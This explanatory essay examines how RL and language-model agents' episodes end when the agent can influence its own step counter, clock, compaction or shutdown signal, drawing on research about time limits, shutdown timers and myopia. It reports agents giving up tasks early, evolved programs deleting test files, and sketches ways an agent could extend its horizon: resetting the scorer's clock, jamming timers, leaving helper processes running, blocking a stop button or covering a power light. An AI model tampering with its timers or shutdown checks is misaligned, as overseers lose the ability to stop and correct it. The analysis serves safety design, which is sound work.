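# When an AI agent's episode ends, if the agent is part of the world that decides it

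## What an episode is, and what changes when the agent is part of the world

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score. The program is the agent, and everything it deals with is its environment. They interact in steps: the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and perhaps a reward, which is a single number. The agent's job is to collect as much reward as it can. Since some actions pay off only later, that means adding up reward over a stretch of time, and researchers call such a stretch an episode. A game of chess is one, and so is a trip through a maze. If the last step of the episode is step T, the total is

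G = R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T)

and the horizon is how far ahead of the present step the last reward that counts can lie.

Suppose a laundry-folding robot has ten minutes to work, folds about one shirt a minute, and gets one point for each shirt it folds before the end. If all goes well, G is 10. A shirt it folds in the eleventh minute adds nothing to G.

*Abstract Reward Processes* (2024) describes the two usual ways to represent the end of an episode mathematically. One adds an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward. The other assigns each state s a probability β(s) that the episode terminates there. Either way, the agent can influence when its episode ends by steering towards or away from terminal states, as when a chess program resigns. But it cannot change which states are terminal, because the problem definition fixes them.

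### Termination and truncation

Training software distinguishes termination, where an episode ends because of something in the task itself, from truncation, where someone cuts it off from outside the task. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for Gymnasium, a library of training environments, lists success, failure and a robot falling over as examples of termination. An experimenter most obviously needs truncation when a task would otherwise run for ever.

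A time limit can be either a termination or a truncation. If the ten-minute limit is part of the robot's task, reaching it is a termination, and the robot's observations have to include the time remaining, which is called time-aware learning. If a technician stops each practice run at ten minutes just to get on with the next one, that is truncation, and the robot may have no information about the limit.

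This matters because of how many agents learn. They estimate what an action is worth by adding its immediate reward to an estimate of what comes next:

target = reward + discount × estimated value of the next state

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The second term is zero after a termination, because no rewards follow, but it stays after a truncation, because more would have followed. Older versions of the library gave a single "done" signal for both kinds of ending and recorded the cause in a separate field. Many programmers did not know about that field and set the term to zero in both cases. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the maintainers looked at the top four search results for a tutorial on one popular algorithm in July 2022 and found that only one handled the difference correctly.

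If designers correctly treat the robot's ten-minute limit as a truncation, the robot learns values that include shirts it would have folded after the limit. Designers can easily miss that the objective they have trained extends past ten minutes, because they see only ten-minute sessions.

### Why people want a limited horizon

A horizon-limited objective gives no weight to anything that happens after the episode ends. This is appealing for safety because the benefits of seizing lasting power take time to arrive, and an agent that gains nothing from later events has less reason to seize it.

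*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) makes the argument about BoMAI, a proposed agent that works inside a closed room and picks its actions to maximize only the current episode's reward. BoMAI can't carry out a plan to gain power in the outside world until the room's door opens, and by then the episode is over and its rewards are final, so the plan is useless to it. An ordinary reinforcement learner does have an incentive to gain power, because enough power over the world would let it control its own reward.

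A more guarded version appears in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether AI systems might behave well in training to get power later. Systems that care only about reward within the episode should generally be less ambitious than such schemers, whose goals may extend very far into the future. But the difference shrinks as episodes get longer, and people want AI for long tasks.

*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the effect of the limit with a toy case in which pressing a button brings +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the present episode presses the button, while one that counts both refrains because pressing would lose it 9 points overall. The hope is for agents that press reliably, because refraining means giving up reward now to get more later, which is also what an agent does when it deceives its trainers.

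All of this assumes that the episode ends when it is supposed to. The limit has to hold both in the world and in the agent's model of the world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* points out that BoMAI is unambitious only if its model represents outside power as useless. The unit that designers call an episode (the intuitive episode) also may not match the span of consequences that training responds to (the incentivized episode).

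### The end as a physical event

The textbook end is out of the agent's reach because it is not in the agent's world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, picture a video-game player, Alexei, who sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. His counterpart in theory is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected value of

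r(k) + … + r(m)

where k is the present step and m is the last one. That m is an index in a formula. No action that AIXI can output changes it.

Emmy, the second character in *Embedded Agency*, lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. An embedded agent like her has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it, including whatever ends its episode.

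A step counter, for instance, is a number in a computer's memory. In *Source code for realros.wrappers.time_limit_wrapper*, from the robot-learning software framework UniROS, the program adds one to a variable at each step and marks the episode as truncated once the count reaches a maximum. A reset puts the variable back to zero. An agent that can only push a simulated cart has no way to edit that variable, but an agent that can run programs on the same machine may be able to. Likewise, a clock is a chip or a message from a time server, and an operator's signal has to travel from the operator's finger to the agent's hardware.

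Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, goes further and holds that "no environment is truly episodic", since real ones have no reset button or timer. He writes that standard reinforcement learning has to assume, among other things, that nothing can destroy the agent or modify its sensors, and that its reward arrives through an incorruptible channel. None of these assumptions holds for a household robot. Miles's own model includes a clock for the whole environment, but it only puts events in order, and he remarks that an outside observer could imagine it. A deadline, by contrast, requires some device to register that the time is up and something to happen as a result.

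Short horizons do not remove the problem. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that an agent that cares only about the present still has an incentive to tamper with the physical implementation of its reward, which includes a timer that determines how long the agent receives reward.

### Three events that people call "the end"

When an episode ends in a simulator, the program simultaneously stops counting reward, stops taking actions from the agent, and resets the world, so the agent's effects stop spreading. In a laundry room, these events don't have to happen together.

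Suppose the score closes at minute ten but the motors stay on. The robot can keep moving until the battery runs out, and its objective no longer favours folding shirts over scattering them. Or suppose the motors stop at minute ten but the supervisor counts the pile at minute twenty. Shirts added in between still score, and the robot can arrange for some to be added by starting a second folding machine before its motors stop. That machine is a helper, meaning any program, agent or person that the main agent starts or recruits and that can act when the main agent does not. Even with the score closed and the motors off, the second machine may still be running, and an order for detergent that the robot placed at minute nine still goes through.

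Even a recorded score can change later. *Scheming AIs* describes a hypothetical model that cares whether anyone ever edits the number in a database that records its reward. Such a model would have an incentive to gain and keep power over arbitrarily long periods. Trainers who revise a past episode's rewards could therefore "extend the episode" without meaning to. If the robot's supervisor may correct Monday's score on Friday, the reward for Monday's session isn't final until Friday, regardless of when the timer ran out.

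The safety argument for a limited horizon depends on the agent's reward being permanently fixed once the episode ends. It does not guarantee that the effects of the agent's actions end then too. An agent with nothing to gain after the episode may still leave processes running that matter a great deal later, because switching them off earns it no reward.

### When an agent gains by delay, and when by haste

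Once an agent can affect when its episode ends, the reward scheme determines whether it gains by delaying the end or hastening it. Let V be the expected further reward if the episode continues, and E the value credited if it ends now. Reward already collected is the same either way, so it can be ignored. The agent gains by delaying the end when V is greater than E, and by hastening it when V is less than E. The gain is the difference between V and E, minus any reward the agent loses by interfering.

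Suppose the robot earns one point per shirt. At minute ten it has folded ten shirts and five remain in the basket. Ending now earns it nothing more, so E = 0. Another five minutes would earn five points, so V = 5, and delay is worth five points. The robot can even gain by giving up work to try for a delay. Suppose that with one minute left it can either fold one more shirt, for a certain point, or spend the minute trying to jam the timer, which would give it five extra minutes if it worked. If jamming succeeds with probability p, it earns 5p points on average, so it is the better choice whenever p is above one in five. If the basket never ran out and a jammed timer gave an extra hour, a one-in-sixty chance of success would be enough to break even.

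Suppose instead that the robot loses one point for every minute until the basket is empty. With four minutes of folding left, V = −4. If the episode can stop with no further loss, E = 0, and the robot does better to unplug itself than to fold. A designer might add a bonus of 6 for finishing, which makes V = −4 + 6 = 2, so carrying on beats unplugging. But if the robot can trigger the "finished" signal with shirts still in the basket and collect the bonus, then E = 6 and hastening gains it four points.

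Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved the two extreme cases in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. For an agent that maximizes reward, they showed that this is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever, so E is 0 even though no one explicitly set it to 0. An idealized agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to reverse the agent's behaviour. Such a shift is normally harmless because it changes the value of every option equally, but here the value of dying stays at zero.

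No computer could run these agents, and Martin and colleagues caution that practical agents may behave differently. The evidence from practical agents comes mostly from imitation learning, in which an agent earns reward for resembling an expert's demonstrations. One common formula for that reward never goes negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect in a simple world with a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal, but the agent can also step back from the middle to the start and repeat the first step. The reward is about 0.3 for the first step, 0.477 for the step to the goal and close to zero for stepping back. With a discount of 0.99, the direct route earns about 0.77 and a route with one loop earns about 1.06, so the agent does better by looping than by copying the expert perfectly. Kostrikov and colleagues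 also report that when the learned reward tends to be negative, agents commonly finish early to avoid further penalties.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that exposes this bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a terminal state immediately. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other, and an algorithm biased towards early endings does well on the second for the wrong reason. An agent under steady penalties may also take any exit that is faster than completing the task, even one the designer didn't intend, according to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020). In all these experiments, the ending was part of the simulator's rules and the agents had no access to the mechanism behind it. The results are therefore good evidence of whether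 rewards push an agent towards or away from ending an episode, but no evidence about whether it would tamper with a real timer.

An agent can have an incentive to delay the end of its episode even if it does not earn a point for every step. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) models shutdown as a terminal state and finds that most reward functions favour avoiding it, roughly because an agent that stays alive can do more. That result concerns agents that maximize their average reward over the long run, which is the kind of objective that a limited horizon is meant to replace. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) treats the same incentive as an advantage. In its setting, people stop the agent when they dislike what it does, and avoiding termination gives the agent more time to collect reward. The agent is meant to learn to behave in ways that people will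 not interrupt, but blocking the stop button would also prolong the run.

Designers can partly control E. Kostrikov and colleagues had their agents learn a reward for the absorbing state instead of using the default of zero, and handling truncation correctly means setting E equal to an estimate of V. But an agent acts on its own estimates of V and E, which can drift. Martin and colleagues showed that a version of AIXI that learns its environment from experience becomes ever more confident that it will survive, however risky its surroundings, because it never observes its own death.

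What the agent would have to interfere with depends on the end rule, the rule that says when an episode is over. There are four basic kinds:

- A step count ends the episode after a fixed number of rounds of interaction, for example when the robot has issued 600 movement commands.
- A clock time ends it at a set moment, such as ten minutes after the start, however many steps the agent has taken by then.
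- An outside signal ends it when a person or another system gives the word, as when the robot's owner presses a stop button.
- A finished task ends it when some test finds the goal met, for instance when a sensor registers an empty basket.

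## Ending after a fixed number of steps

A step count, such as the laundry robot's 600 movement commands, is the end rule that comes closest to the textbook. The count is exact and doesn't drift as a clock can, and it doesn't depend on an operator or on anyone judging whether the laundry is finished. In the formal model, the agent also can't manipulate the count, even if it would gain a great deal from a longer episode, because every action reduces the number of steps left by one.

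### Solving backwards from the last step

Let V(n, s) be the most reward that an agent in state s can expect when n steps remain. It satisfies

V(0, s) = 0

V(n, s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + expected value of V(n − 1, s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. This is the finite-horizon Bellman equation. Each value depends only on values with one step fewer to go, so anyone who knows the rules of the environment can start at the last step, where only the immediate reward matters, and work backwards. The calculation takes n rounds, and it needs no discount because the total is finite.

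Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example that they call the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A. It can stay there for no reward, or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap with no exit, and every further step there costs 1. Suppose the episode lasts three steps. An agent in B can only lose a point per step, so V(1, B) = −1 and V(2, B) = −2. The choices in A are then:

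| Steps left | Stay in A | Jump to B | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | jump |
| 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | stay |
| 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | stay |

The best plan is to stay twice and then jump, for a total of 1. The trap doesn't lower the score because the episode ends before the first penalty. Pardo and colleagues saw the same behavior in a simulated one-legged robot with a limit of 300 steps. It learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which added distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued.

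The equation also gives the value of tampering, since one extra step is worth V(n + 1, s) − V(n, s). The laundry robot needs about 60 commands to fold a shirt, so with a full basket, 60 extra commands are worth one point, and setting the counter back from 600 to zero is worth ten. The formal model contains no action that adds steps or resets the counter, so the agent never weighs that gain against other options.

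### Why the agent has to know the count

In the table, the best action in state A changes with the number of steps left. An agent that doesn't observe this number can't follow the plan, because A looks the same every time. With three steps, its best option is to stay put and earn nothing.

Such an agent also learns the wrong values. Its learning target for what looks like a single state includes the value of the next state at every step except the last, so its estimate settles at an inaccurate average. To this agent, the end of the episode looks random, with a probability that seems to depend on its own behavior. An agent that stays in its starting state for all T steps sees the episode end there one time in T, while one that always moves away never sees it end there.

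Pardo and colleagues recommend time-aware learning and tested it with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks. Performance improved on several of them, most clearly without discounting, where ordinary PPO often failed badly. Time-aware agents can also adjust how much risk they take. In one task, a driver behind a queue of cars can wait, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. The driver scores only by reaching the exit. The time-aware agent learned to choose based on its distance from the exit and the time left, while an agent that couldn't observe the time left could only learn a fixed choice for each position.

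An agent may be able to work out how far into an episode it is even if designers don't tell it. Pardo and colleagues note that observations often contain clues to the time, such as the distance covered, and that an agent can measure the elapsed steps itself if the limit never changes.

The opposite mistake is to teach an agent that a cut-off is a true ending. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where each move costs 1 and practice episodes last three steps. If the limit is only a training convenience, the agent should always head for the goal worth 50. An agent that treated the cut-off as an ending headed for whichever goal was nearer, even when three steps were too few to reach it. When they kept the value of the next state in the target at each cut-off, the agent learned to head for the larger goal. With the same correction,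 the one-legged robot practised in episodes of only 200 steps and then kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The correction removes the limit from the objective, so it suits a hopping robot but not a horizon-limited agent.

### A counter inside the world

In the formal model, n falls by one by definition, but in a real system a program has to do the subtraction, and another program has to determine when a step has happened.

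A step has no fixed duration. If the robot normally issues one command per second, 600 commands take ten minutes. But if "wait until the dryer stops" is a valid command, a single step can last an hour, and work the robot started earlier continues during that hour. Suppose the robot has 60 commands left, enough to fold one more shirt itself. It uses one to switch on a machine that folds a shirt a minute, and the other 59 to wait a minute each. The episode still ends at exactly 600 commands, but the last 60 take nearly an hour and produce about 59 folded shirts. The robot hasn't tampered with the counter, which never included the machine's steps. That omission matters for other end rules too.

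*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes a similar case in a project that used simulated evolution to repair faulty computer programs. The project limited how much processor time a program could use, to avoid runaway computation. Evolution produced programs that slept forever and never reached the limit, because a sleeping program performs no computation. The search found these programs because waiting did not count toward the limit; the programs themselves had no plan to outlast anything.

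An agent may also affect how much of the world's time each step covers. The same collection describes soft-bodied creatures that evolved in a simulator which, to save computation, used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected this. The correcting force then pushed the creatures along without any effort of their own. The experimenters fixed this by raising the minimum size and adjusting the simulator.

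Whether an agent can change the step counter depends on where the designers put it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of a service for long-running agents built on Claude, the company's language model. That version used one container, a walled-off portion of a computer, for the session record, the program that ran the agent and the workspace where the agent's code ran. A step counter in that container would have been next to code the agent had written. Anthropic later moved the record and the program that ran the agent out of the container to improve reliability and protect passwords. Programs can add events to the record but not remove them, so a count based on it should only go up.

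A program with direct access to the files used for scoring can corrupt the score even when nobody intends to cheat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes another program-repair experiment, in which each program was scored by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers. A step counter in a writable file is vulnerable to the same kind of accident, and more vulnerable to an agent that can work out what the file is for.

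### Counting the world's steps instead

One response is to count the environment's steps rather than the agent's. This fits naturally with the formalism in Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In the standard picture, an agent thinks outside the environment, and the environment pauses until the agent produces a result. Orseau and Ring first let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code and memory. They then have the environment compute the agent, as a physical world computes a robot by moving charge through the robot's chips.

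Let π(t) be the agent's entire state, code and memory included, at step t of the environment. The value of a history is

V(history before t) = sum over possible π(t) of ρ(π(t) | history) × [ γ(t) × u(history to t) + V(history to t) ]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces the state π(t), u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γ(t) is a horizon function that sets the weight of step t. These weights add up to 1. A fixed limit of m steps is the special case in which γ(t) is 1/m up to step m and zero afterwards.

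This formula has no "max over actions", unlike the Bellman equation, because the environment's laws determine what the agent does once it is running. The only choice is which program to start with, so the best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those up to some maximum length. The environment also determines how much computation the agent gets, so there is no separate allowance for thinking time.

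This closes the waiting loophole. If the robot waits an hour for the dryer, it has an hour less of its horizon left, because t keeps advancing. The robot also can't shift the horizon by editing its memory, because γ is a function of t, and t is not stored in the robot.

But a designer can't obtain a counter that reads t. Orseau and Ring note that the horizon function helps to define which starting program is best, and need not appear in that program. If the designers want the robot to stop at step m, they must build a device that registers step m and cuts the power, and the robot can interfere with that device. An agent chosen by this formula would gain nothing from running past m, but it would gain from disabling a device that was due to stop it sooner. The formula is also far harder to use than the Bellman equation because it needs a model of the whole environment, and Orseau and Ring say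 that we "greatly lack insight" into ρ.

A more practical option is to give each step a fixed length. Orseau and Ring describe an earlier proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a program runs for a set time at each step, such as a hundredth of a second, and the system substitutes a default action if the program hasn't chosen one. This prevents an agent from lengthening a step by thinking for longer, but it effectively makes the step count a clock, with the same weaknesses.

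### What counts as a step for a language model

The software around a language model agent, usually called a harness, can limit the agent's tokens, tool calls, turns or context window. The model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A tool call is a request to run a program or fetch a document. A turn is one round in which the model responds and receives a result. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

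*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses different limits for different tasks: 2,500 tokens for a box-pushing puzzle, 3,500 tokens for a search task, and 160 turns for repairing software. Any run that exceeds its limit counts as a failure. In a fourth task, managing a warehouse, 12 turns covered 24 simulated weeks, so each turn represented two weeks. Rounds in the real world also vary a great deal. Anthropic describes a system in which one agent designs a web page while a second clicks through it and sends back criticism. Runs of 5 to 15 rounds took up to four hours. Some models can now run several commands at once, so agents can also do more within a step.

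A token limit is rarely the only thing that can end a model's answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats the answer's length as the smaller of the limit and the length at which the model would have finished without it. The limit is a fixed count, but the model can always end sooner by declaring itself done.

A limit on the context window is weaker still, because harnesses routinely make room when the window fills. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary, and the agent carries on. Anthropic also offers a feature that deletes old tool results as an agent approaches its token limit. The window can fill many times in one task, so its size doesn't limit the length of the run.

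Some harnesses now leave compaction to the model. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, compared two approaches in NOOA, a harness made by NVIDIA. In one, the harness summarized the history when the window was 80% full. In the other, the model saw how full the window was and could replace any range of events with its own summary. When GPT-6.1 Sol did this, its next request was typically 3.7 times shorter, which would take a window from 85% full to about 23%. If the episode ended when the window filled up, the model could postpone the end by summarizing, which is an ordinary, permitted action.

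Total tokens are a firmer measure, but they depend on how the harness counts. The harness resends the history each time the model takes a turn, so a cumulative count includes the same text repeatedly. Devoto and colleagues ran the model Kimi K3 on a set of document questions with a window of 32,000 tokens. It processed 62 million input tokens when the harness handled compaction and 36 million when the model did, with similar scores. A cumulative limit would have stopped the model much sooner when the harness handled compaction, even though the window size was the same.

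A restart can reset the step count. In Anthropic's newer service, a session isn't tied to a context window or to a running program. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the session record and resumes from the last event. A counter kept only in the old harness's memory would start again from zero, so a limit on the whole session has to use the record. The designers have to decide whether the episode is one window, one run of the harness, or the whole session, because an agent that can cause a crash could exploit the wrong choice to get more steps.

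### Behaviour near a perceived limit

Time-aware learning assumes that the agent has an accurate count, but language models often act on a poor estimate. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes a model in a coding agent that took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to estimate that its context window would soon run out, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term is not evidence that the model feels anything.

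*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured this behaviour in six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs. All the puzzles fitted comfortably within the models' limits. The researchers searched the models' reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete. Models gave up for this reason in 5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 73% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) of their failed attempts. After allowing for the model and the number of disks, attempts with such statements were about 15 percentage points less likely to succeed. Models that made these statements overestimated their token use by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the attempt, so the figures don't directly show what a model expected when it gave up.

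The model could not have solved some of the abandoned puzzles anyway. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a smaller model on correct solutions free of such statements. On seven-disk puzzles, a size it had not trained on, the rate of these statements fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%.

Some models wrap up early more than others. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so often that compaction didn't solve the problem, and its engineers had to hand the work to a fresh agent with an empty window. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this. But when Devoto and colleagues warned models that a 64,000-token window was nearly full, Claude Opus 5.5, a later model in the same line, usually returned an answer, although it could have made room and continued. The other three models mostly compacted. The warning was accurate, so this result differs from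 stopping because of a mistaken estimate.

Models can also stop well short of any limit. *Compiled Agency* (2026) examined sessions in which coding agents developed programs to play games. When results hadn't reached a ceiling, each model tended to stop after a characteristic amount of text, counting text it had read more than once. The paper calls this amount an "effective transcript budget" and uses it to predict when sessions stop, without claiming that the models keep such a count internally. Only 38 of 330 sampled sessions lasted long enough for the harness to compact any text.

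Lin and colleagues found the opposite error. They replayed agents' runs turn by turn and asked each agent how many more tokens, turns or other resources it would need. In all four tasks, all five models underestimated what they needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that would fail, the models still usually predicted success after using 60% of the budget. These findings are compatible with Cognition's, because a model can underestimate how much it has left, which makes it stop too early, and also underestimate how much it needs, which makes it carry on with a hopeless task.

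The scoring can make stopping early sensible even when the agent's estimates are perfect. Suppose an agent has a draft with a 50% chance of passing. More work would raise that to 90%, but the agent has only a 40% chance of finishing the work before the limit, and a run that goes over scores zero. Continuing gives a 36% chance of success (V in the earlier comparison) and submitting now gives 50% (E), so the agent should submit the draft. None of these experiments shows whether models stop early for this reason, and none tested whether a model would alter a counter to get more steps.

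Cognition remedied the shortcuts by switching on a window of one million tokens and capping use at 200,000, after which the model behaved as though it had plenty of room. With a horizon-limited agent, the same remedy would weaken the limit it works under. If a laundry robot expects 3,000 commands but the harness will stop it at 600, it has less reason to rush its last shirt. It also has a reason to start projects that produce results at command 2,000, and those projects may continue after the harness stops it.

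## Ending at a time on the clock

A clock deadline closes the waiting loophole in a step count, because time the laundry robot spends waiting for the dryer counts toward its ten minutes. The deadline also covers the folding machine, which the step count left out, so shirts from that machine score nothing after minute ten.

But an objective that stops at minute ten doesn't make the robot switch off then, because everything it does afterwards is worth zero. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, proposed a reward design called a shutdown timer, which gives an agent a reason to be off by a fixed time. He doesn't claim the idea is new, but he gives a short proof that it works for an agent that always follows the best available plan.

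### How the shutdown timer works

Theorists usually assume that an agent has the same reward function at every moment and discounts later rewards exponentially, so that each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. They assume this so that the agent's preferences stay consistent over time. Suppose instead that a robot always counts only the next ten minutes. At minute 0 it would accept a tiny reward for agreeing to be switched off at minute 10, because it doesn't yet count anything after that. At minute 9 it would give up several shirts to get out of the agreement, so anyone who noticed this could exploit it.

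Dalrymple points out that an agent with a clock can avoid such reversals without exponential discounting, if its rewards depend on the date instead of the delay. Let R(t, s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s at time t. From a starting time t₀, the agent's utility is

U = R(t₀, s, a) + R(t₀ + 1, s′, a′) + …

where each term uses the state and action at that time. The function can change from one time to the next in almost any way, provided the rewards stay small enough for the sum to be finite. A robot with this kind of objective takes the same view at minute 0 and at minute 9 of a shirt folded at minute 11, which is that it is worth nothing.

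The next step is to join two objectives in sequence. A time-bounded utility function is a pair (τ, R), where τ is a number of steps and R gives the rewards for times 0 to τ − 1. Joining (τ₁, R₁) to (τ₂, R₂) gives an objective that lasts τ₁ + τ₂ steps, with

R(t) = R₁(t) if t is less than τ₁

R(t) = R₂(t − τ₁) otherwise

To build a shutdown timer, the designer makes the task the first phase and a penalty the second. If the task's reward at each step lies between L and H, the penalty phase is

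R₂ = 0 if the agent is shut down

R₂ = −C × τ₁ × (H − L) if it isn't

The task can change the agent's total by at most τ₁ × (H − L). The penalty is C times that amount, where C is a number above 1 that the designer chooses, so one step of penalty outweighs any change the task can make.

If the robot has ten one-minute steps, rewards from 0 to 1, and C = 20, the penalty is 20 × 10 × 1 = 200. It scores 10 − 200 = −190 if it folds ten shirts and stays on, but 0 if it switches itself off at once without folding any.

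For the proof, let p be the probability that an optimal agent is off in time, and suppose that some other policy (a rule for choosing actions) is certain to be off in time. At best, the optimal agent collects the full task reward and pays the penalty only when it is still on, so its expected total is at most

τ₁ × H − (1 − p) × C × τ₁ × (H − L)

The policy that is certain to shut down gets at least τ₁ × L. If p were below 1 − 1/C, then 1 − p would be above 1/C, and the expected penalty would be more than τ₁ × (H − L). The optimal agent would then get less than τ₁ × L. But an optimal agent can't do worse than an available policy, so p must be at least 1 − 1/C.

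For the robot, the bound is 95%. A plan with only a 90% chance of being off would score at most 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10, and the robot can score 0 by just switching off. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for staying on to earn all ten points and switching off to earn none. If the robot can always switch off within its last minute, it loses at most one shirt by doing so. Any plan with more than a 1 in 200 chance of staying on then scores worse than switching off in the last minute, so the probability of shutdown is at least 99.5%.

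An agent can learn this objective with the time-aware methods that work for a step count. The backward calculation starts at the end of the penalty phase.

The guarantee applies only to optimal agents, and a trained program may pursue some other goal in situations its training didn't cover. The timer also doesn't respond to anyone's instructions, and during the task phase the robot still has reason to avoid being switched off early. In Dalrymple's example, the robot can secure itself against interference in two minutes. That is a fifth of its working time, so it is worthwhile if the robot would otherwise face more than a 20% chance of an early shutdown. The timer doesn't stop the robot from building a successor without a time limit, or from serving some longer-lived agent in return for help with the laundry.

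Long tasks need a series of short runs, with a person deciding after each one whether to start another. The time limit works only if training doesn't credit choices in an earlier run with rewards from a later one. If it does, the two runs form a single incentivized episode, even if a timer separates them.

### Elapsed time and the clock's reading

Dalrymple argues that an optimal agent wouldn't want to defeat its timer by changing the clock. If the robot set its clock back, it would later believe it had time left, keep folding and incur the penalty. The robot can foresee this before it changes the clock, and the result is terrible by its present objective.

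The argument depends on what t stands for. Suppose the robot has folded nine shirts and has one minute left. It can use that minute to switch itself off. Or it can use the minute to set the clock back to zero, then fold nine more shirts and switch itself off when the clock next approaches ten.

| What the robot does in minute ten | Total if t is real elapsed time | Total if t is the clock's reading |
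|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off | 9 | 9 |
| Sets the clock back to zero and carries on | 9 − 200 = −191 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

If t is real elapsed time, Dalrymple is clearly right. Setting the clock back doesn't postpone the penalty, and it makes the robot more likely to incur it. Even a robot that tracked the true time some other way would have wasted a minute.

If t is the clock's reading, setting the clock back is the better plan, and the robot can repeat it every ten minutes for as long as there are shirts. It can do this while knowing that an hour has passed, because its objective gives no weight to that fact. The proof fails where it caps the task reward at τ₁ × H. That cap assumes the task phase contains at most τ₁ steps, but a robot that can reset the clock can fit in any number of them.

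Designers can't simply choose the first kind of objective, because a program has to compute the reward, and that program has to read the time from a clock. In practice, the robot and the scoring program may use different clocks. The robot incurs the penalty if it falsifies its own clock, but if it falsifies the scoring program's clock, it avoids the penalty and collects extra shirts. Dalrymple's argument therefore gives the robot good reason to keep its own clock accurate, but a robot that maximizes the program's output still has good reason to slow the program's clock.

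Training may not determine whether an agent cares about elapsed time or the reading on the scorer's clock. As long as nobody tampers with a clock in training, the two agree at every step, so an agent that cares about either one earns the same reward. The difference appears only when the agent first gets a chance to change the reading. This is a strong reason to put the scorer's clock out of the agent's reach, which requires a trusted source of time.

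An agent that cares about real elapsed time also cares what its clock shows. If the owner sets the robot's clock forward five minutes to make it stop early, the robot stands to lose five shirts, so it has reason to check the time elsewhere and correct the clock.

### Doubt about whether time is up

Critics of the proposal objected that a real agent can never be completely sure what time it is, so it may carry on in case its clock is wrong.

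This is a serious problem for a ten-minute limit without a penalty phase. Suppose the robot's clock has passed ten minutes, but the robot assigns a 1% chance that the clock is fast and there is still time to fold one more shirt. Folding that shirt is worth 0.01 points on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the robot should fold it. The same reasoning applies a minute later with a smaller probability, which never quite reaches zero.

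With the penalty phase, a robot unsure of the time should stop early instead of carrying on. This leaves some laundry unfolded but is the safer mistake. Let q be the chance that one more shirt would take the robot past the deadline. Folding it gains a point with probability 1 − q and loses 200 with probability q, so the robot should fold it only if q is below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. If the clock's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten seconds, the robot should start a shirt only if it expects to finish at least about 26 seconds before the deadline.

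Once the deadline has certainly passed, a penalty phase of a single step gives a robot that somehow stayed on no further reason to switch off, because it has already lost its 200 points. A penalty phase of sixty steps would give it a reason for another hour, but longer penalties make a second kind of doubt worse.

### Doubt about whether the agent is off

An agent may also foresee that its shutdown might fail. It then has an incentive to leave something behind that checks whether it is off and shuts it down if it isn't. A robot that does this extends its influence past the deadline because it wants to meet the deadline. The test for being shut down must also be hard to fool. If the scoring program checks a power light, the robot can cover the light instead of shutting down.

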